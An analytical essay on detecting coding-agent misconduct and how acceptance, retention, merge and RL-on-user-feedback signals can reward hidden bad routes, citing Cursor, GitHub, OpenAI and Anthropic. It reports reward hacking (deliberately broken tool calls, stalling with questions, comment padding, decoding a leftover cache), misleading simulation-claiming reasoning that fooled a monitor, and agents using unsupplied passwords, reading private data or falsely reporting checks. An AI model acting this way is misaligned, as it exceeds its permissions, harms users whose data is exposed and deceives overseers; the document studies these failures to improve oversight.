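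AI laboratories have started to search coding sessions directly for bad conduct. OpenAI uses a system to review its staff's sessions with coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the system covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff who were deliberately testing it. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for things like coherent scheming. The system flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but this is a modest test, since employees could report only what they had noticed. It also flagged incidents they had not reported, which is direct evidence that session records contain conduct that users miss.

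Ordinary companies can also buy analysis of their sessions, but it usually serves another purpose. Cursor's Conversation Insights, which is on by default for Enterprise customers, examines the code and context in each agent session and sorts sessions by type of work, such as bug fixing or documentation. It also rates how complex the task was and how specific the developer's prompts were. None of the default categories concerns the agent's conduct, so it would probably label the session with the copied birth dates as bug fixing.

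Enterprise customers can define their own categories, so one could presumably add a category for sessions in which the agent used a password nobody had supplied. Cursor's analysis of Grok Bot, which does office work such as customer support, comes a little closer to measuring conduct. It records whether the bot only gave advice, waited for approval or completed the action by itself. But the user may have wanted the bot to act alone, so this doesn't measure whether the bot did anything wrong.

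### Why the evidence can go unnoticed

Coding agents produce far too many session records for people to read. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot activity from June 2026 that contained 13 million sessions and 761 million model calls, or about 59 calls per session. Nearly every call involved the use of a tool. Even someone who opened the right session could easily overlook one careless command.

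After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. That was too many for people to read, so the company had Claude review them. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring about incidents that involved the internet, but the first pass could easily miss an agent that read the theatre's customer records without leaving the theatre's own network.

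Privacy protections are sensible, but they also make it harder for an outsider to find out what an agent did. A session record may contain a company's code, everything the developer typed and the contents of the files that the agent opened. If the theatre stored its sessions to catch misuse of customer data, the record of the leap-day fix could hold another copy of the birth dates. Cursor runs its classification on the user's computer, and its default classifiers keep personal data there. Some of Anthropic's customers have chosen zero data retention, so the company has no stored sessions of theirs to review.

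Reading a record closely doesn't always settle the matter, because the model's written reasoning can be misleading. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly written that it was working in a simulation. By September, the company had concluded that this reasoning was biased. In one experiment, it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

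The reasoning can mislead an automated reader in the same way. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted that the environment was simulated. The record contained all the actions, so a reader who paid more attention to them than to the commentary had a better chance of catching the incident. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

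### All the routes side by side

The table below covers shortcuts in the code and routes outside it. For the four signals, "registers" means the count normally changes when an agent takes the route. "Registers late or by chance" means the count changes only if somebody happens to notice or the damage appears in time. Task completion here depends on whether the project's own tests pass.

Session records normally contain evidence of what the agent did outside the code, available to anyone who reads them. The exception is licensed code. If the agent copied it from a web page, the record should include the visit, but if the model reproduced it from its training, the record may contain nothing about where it came from.

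| Route | Acceptance | Retention | Merge | Task completion | Session records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test altered or skipped | Registers late or by chance | Registers late or by chance | Registers late or by chance | Does not register | Registers |
| Test deleted | Registers late or by chance | Does not register | Registers late or by chance | Does not register | Registers |
| Code that fits only the test, or hides an error | Registers late or by chance | Registers late or by chance | Registers late or by chance | Does not register | Registers |
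| Licensed code copied without its notice | Registers late or by chance | Registers late or by chance | Registers late or by chance | Does not register | Registers late or by chance |
| Password or token used without permission | Does not register | Does not register | Does not register | Does not register | Registers |
| Private data read or sent | Does not register | Does not register | Does not register | Does not register | Registers |
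| Files or databases deleted outside the repository | Does not register | Does not register | Registers late or by chance | Registers late or by chance | Registers |
| Systems outside the task reached | Does not register | Does not register | Does not register | Does not register | Registers |
| False report that checks were run | Registers late or by chance | Registers late or by chance | Registers late or by chance | Registers late or by chance | Registers |

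## What happens when products are compared or trained on these signals?

Vendors also use these signals to decide which version of a product to release, and some use them to train its models. Both uses favor whatever raises the signals. Most bad ways of completing a task that involve actions outside the code don't change the signals, so neither use discourages them. If a bad method also helps an agent finish more tasks, it can make a new version look better.

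### Choosing between two versions

Vendors usually compare two versions of a product with an *A/B test*, which gives each version to randomly chosen users and compares a measured outcome. Because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, it avoids many of the problems that distort comparisons between rival agents, such as differences in their tasks and projects.

GitHub uses A/B tests for Copilot's *next edit suggestions*, which predict the change a developer will want to make next. It trains dozens of candidate models a month, runs them on prepared test cases, and has engineers at GitHub and Microsoft try them. The most promising models then handle a small percentage of real requests. The table gives GitHub's results for three releases in 2025, each compared with the model in use at the time. The last column combines the changes in suggestions shown and acceptance rate, assuming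 both are relative changes.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate at which users hid suggestions | Suggestions accepted, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | About +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | About the same |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | About −4% |

In May, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before, and in November slightly fewer. The acceptance rate rose because Copilot showed fewer unwanted suggestions. That may well be an improvement, since some developers had complained of too many suggestions, though others wanted more. But a manager who saw only the 26.5% figure might think Copilot had become a quarter more useful.

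GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer without finding one good enough to replace the May model. Selection on this scale has some of the same effects as training, because GitHub keeps the models that do well on its measures and drops the rest, even though the A/B test doesn't change any model.

Cursor runs similar tests on its coding agent's *harness*, the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools (Heule and Katz, *Continually improving our agent harness*). To judge the agent's work, Cursor measures retention, which it calls "Keep Rate", and has a language model read users' replies to assess whether they were satisfied. Cursor treats a pasted error report as a reliable sign of failure, and moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success.

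These tests can help a company avoid a bad decision. For example, Cursor tried a more expensive model for summarising long sessions, but dropped the idea because the model made a negligible difference to quality.

### Rewarding Tab for accepted suggestions

A vendor can also train a model on the signal through *reinforcement learning*, which gives the model's actions numerical rewards and makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor did this in 2025 with Tab, its inline completion. Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Each time, it shows either a suggestion or nothing.

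Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

If the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance averages −0.15. Showing nothing has a reward of zero, so a model that maximises its reward will show the first suggestion and withhold the second. Rewards of 0.85 and −0.15 would lower the threshold for showing a suggestion from 25% to 15%, which an older Copilot filter apparently used. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also depends on a suggestion's size and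 on jumps to other places in the code.

Tab varies what it suggests, and training makes accepted suggestions more likely in similar situations and rejected ones less likely, so Cursor doesn't have to give it the value of *p*. The mathematics requires each update to use suggestions from the current model, so Cursor has to release every new version to users before it can calculate the next one. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

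The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 25, so rejections would fall from 75 to 54. As with Copilot's later releases, nearly all of the gain is that users have fewer suggestions to dismiss.

The illustrative reward depends only on whether the user accepts. If a developer presses Tab without noticing that the line is wrong, the reward is 0.75, the same as for the correct line. Across millions of users, enough people will notice an obvious error to lower the average reward for suggestions that contain it. A subtle error may barely lower the average.

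### Short fragments and long comments

Rewarding acceptance can also make suggestions worse in ways that users do notice. In *When to Show a Suggestion*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used two weeks of Copilot logs, covering about 169,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft, to build a model that predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion, so that Copilot could hide those likely to be rejected.

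Hiding suggestions that programmers would probably reject raises the acceptance rate even if Copilot's code is no better. In the test data, programmers had accepted 22.5% of suggestions. At one setting, the filter would have hidden 52.9% of them, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. Out of 1,000 suggestions, it would have hidden 529, including about 46 that programmers had accepted. The remaining 471 would include about 179 accepted suggestions, a rate of 38%. The paper's formula gives 45.6%, which the paper describes as a likely overestimate. At 38%, the acceptance rate would be more than two-thirds higher than before, but programmers would no longer see about a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted.

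Mozannar and colleagues then tried using predicted acceptance to choose which suggestion to show. They took 164 Python problems with known solutions, typically seven lines long, and cut each solution off at every possible point. Every fragment was correct but incomplete, so the best choice was the complete solution. But when the model was given between one and three lines of the solution, the fragment it rated most likely to be accepted ended within the first fifth in more than 60 of the problems. In at least 40, that fragment was a single token, which is a word or piece of a word.

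A short fragment is more likely to be what the programmer wants than a full solution. If each line of a seven-line solution has an independent 90% chance of being right, all seven together have only a 48% chance. Splitting suggestions up would therefore raise the acceptance rate, as Ziegler and colleagues had warned.

The bias did not appear when the model saw only a description of the problem. Mozannar and colleagues also point out that their predictor had learned from Copilot's own suggestions, which may already have been short. They only ranked fragments and did not train a model to write them.

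GitHub seems to have run into the same problem with the real product. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It also began to optimise for *accepted and retained characters*, which measures how much accepted text stays in the code. A one-word suggestion adds little to that total, so splitting a good answer into small pieces no longer improves the score. The new model scored 20% higher on this measure and had a 12% higher acceptance rate.

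Models can also make completions too long. An early version that GitHub trained with reinforcement learning did this by adding too many comments, which GitHub calls reward hacking. Comments can't make a test fail, and a busy developer may not bother to delete them, so they are an easy way to add characters that stay in the code.

GitHub doesn't say that retained characters were part of that version's reward, or explain how it noticed the padding. It says it added guardrails that penalise unnecessary comments, and it now recommends watching several measures at once. Watching several helps when they have different weaknesses, as acceptance and retained characters do, but not with a fault that doesn't show up in any of them.

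GitHub first trained its model for next edit suggestions on internal pull requests. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing. GitHub attributes this to the data, which included the finished change but not the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts or the moments when a developer was right to leave the code alone. GitHub had to record volunteers' editing sessions instead.

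### Composer's five-hour loop

Cursor trains Composer, the model for its coding agent, mostly in simulated sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving the model a task and a copy of a codebase, letting it make several attempts, and adjusting it according to how good the solutions are.

A simulation can reproduce the computer fairly well, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says the model can also sometimes work out that an environment is fake and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

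Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the cycle:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer and records how users respond to it.
2. It turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. It uses the rewards to calculate new values for the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what the model does.
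4. It runs the updated model on a set of tests, including tasks from its own engineers' past sessions, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the update and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several versions of Composer in a day. Cursor reports an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, an earlier version of the model:

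| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Time taken to respond | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error, and it doesn't say whether the changes are relative. If they are, and 10% of users had been sending dissatisfied follow-ups, that share would have fallen to about 9.7%. Effects of this size are believable for a product with so many users, and all three changes are in the right direction. The persistence figure is the hardest to interpret, because an agent can raise it by making better edits or by avoiding edits that users might undo, which Composer at one point learned to do.

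### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer often has to call a *tool*, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to avoid negative rewards by deliberately sending a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail.

Composer could learn to send broken calls even though Cursor threw those examples away. When an honest attempt fails and is penalised, training makes that attempt less likely and the alternatives, including a broken call, more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. It doesn't say how it discovered the behaviour.

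In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This exploit was harder to distinguish from good work because Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, which Cursor does not describe further, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the share of responses containing an edit would have kept falling steeply.

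Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor caught this through monitoring, and their post includes a chart of Composer's edit percentage over time. They changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour but don't say how. Zero reward for inaction usefully stops Tab from showing low-confidence suggestions, but it had a different effect in Composer, because someone who asks for a bug fix usually wants an edit.

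Asking more questions could also have improved the persistence figure in the A/B test. Suppose Composer makes 100 edits and users keep 80, including 8 of the 20 riskiest. If it asks questions instead of making those 20 edits, users keep 72 of the remaining 80. Persistence rises from 80% to 90%, but users get eight fewer edits that they wanted. Cursor doesn't say whether the version it tested behaved this way.

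### Are real users harder to fool?

Cursor accepts that training on real use creates more opportunities for reward hacking, since a model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores the data. But it argues that a model is less likely to get away with it. When a model cheats in a simulation, it gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Cursor says that "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving", and that each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

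Part of this is well supported. Maintainers recruited by METR (2026) rejected many patches that an automated grader had passed. Real tasks also lack some of the loopholes of artificial ones. In one of Cursor's training exercises, the model has to rebuild a feature that has been removed from a working program. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once found a leftover cache file and decoded it to recover part of a deleted function. When a developer asks for a new feature, there is usually no deleted code to recover.

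The exploits in real use are less reassuring. Users' annoyance improves the model only if the reward reflects it. A user can see that the agent asked a question instead of fixing the bug, but the reward still favored asking until Cursor changed it. By Cursor's account, the company's own monitoring exposed the problem. Monitoring tools also exposed the tricks in simulated training.

Cursor argues that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". Cursor can move closer to this by correcting the reward each time it finds a gap, but users' behaviour won't reveal gaps that come from failures they don't notice.

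The agent that fixed the leap-day bug tested its fix on real customers' birth dates. The developer saw that the bug was gone, kept the edit and moved on to the next feature. Keep Rate counts the edit as kept, and a model reading her messages would reasonably classify her as satisfied. She would have objected to the copied data, but she didn't know about it, so nobody filed a bug report.

Training on these signals may reinforce bad steps along with good ones. In Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor applies the final reward to everything the model produced during a session, including its own summaries of earlier work. If a company used users' reactions as the reward in the same way, and an agent used a colleague's password while making a successful fix, training would also make the agent more likely to use the password.

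Rewarding an agent for a successful result can also reinforce improper steps it took along the way, such as using a password it found instead of stopping to ask for access. If the password made no difference to the result, this effect should roughly cancel out over many sessions, because agents that didn't use one would earn the same reward. The danger is greatest when the improper step helps the agent succeed. A vendor that corrects a model for asking too many questions has to take care not to discourage it from asking permission.

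Cursor notes that one mistake among hundreds of tool calls has little effect on the final reward, so when training Composer 2.5 it added feedback at the point of the mistake. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a hint listing the available tools, then trains the model to act without the hint as it would with it. Cursor also used this method for coding style and communication. A company could use it to discourage the misuse of passwords, but someone would first have to find the misuse in the session record.

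Longer tasks will probably make users' reactions less informative about the steps an agent took. Composer now gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect that agents will increasingly work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. They think feedback will be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete outcome. That should help a vendor learn whether the outcome was good, but the user will have seen fewer of the steps that led to it.

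None of these accounts by Cursor and GitHub describes a model that learned to misuse passwords or private data because users rewarded the results. But the companies could report only the exploits they noticed, so the absence of such a case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

Data from real sessions have also become more important to training. According to Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.5*, the company trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data recording how developers and agents work together. SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion (The Information, *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*), and the product is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Cursor's announcement doesn't explain how it selected the sessions. If a vendor chose sessions that ended with a satisfied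 user, it would include some in which the agent took a bad route that the user never discovered.

### An A/B test that rewards a bad route

Suppose a vendor uses merge rate to compare two versions of an agent. Projects merge 70% of the old version's pull requests. The new version works identically except on 2% of tasks, where it misbehaves in a way the diff doesn't show, such as using a password nobody gave it. These tasks are hard, and projects merge only 40% of the old version's attempts at them. The misbehavior raises that rate to 70%.

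The overall merge rate rises by 0.02 × (0.70 − 0.40), or 0.6 percentage points. If reviewers instead caught and rejected every case, it would fall by 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8 points. With 100,000 tasks for each version, the results would be:

| Version | Merged, of 2,000 hard tasks | Merged, of 98,000 other tasks | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 69,200 | 70.0% |
| New, if nobody notices the bad route | 1,400 | 69,200 | 70.6% |
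| New, if reviewers reject every case | 0 | 69,200 | 69.2% |

If nobody notices the bad route, it counts in the new version's favour. Reviewers who rejected every case they caught and merged the rest at 70% would need to catch about 43% of the cases for the two versions to tie. If they caught fewer, the version that misuses passwords would score higher.

Even perfect reviewers would produce an effect that is hard to measure. A common rule of thumb for the number of tasks needed in each group is

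*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the merge rate and *d* is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For a fall of 0.8 points from 70%, *n* is 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.008², or about 52,000 tasks per group. The real number would be higher, because tasks from the same user or project aren't independent.

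A large vendor can run a test of that size, but most customers can't. A company that tries each version on 1,000 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about six points. As the behaviour gets rarer, detecting it quickly becomes impractical even for a vendor. If the agent took the bad route on 0.2% of tasks and reviewers still caught every case, the test would need about 5 million tasks per group.

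A new release also usually changes several things at once. If other improvements added one point to the merge rate, the version with the bad route would still score 0.2 points higher than the previous release, even if reviewers made no mistakes. A vendor looking only at the merge rate would have no reason to hold it back.

The bad route's advantage could show up more easily in training than in the A/B test. On the hard tasks alone, the bad route raises the merge rate from 40% to 70%, and by the same rule of thumb, about 44 attempts of each kind are enough to detect the difference. Cursor's simulated training already compares several attempts at the same task. If a vendor made such comparisons with merges as the reward, the model could learn the bad route from a few dozen of them, long before the overall merge rate visibly changed.

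Session records would make the behaviour much easier to find. If it occurs in 2% of sessions, a random sample of 150 sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one instance. A person or model reading the sample would still have to recognise it.
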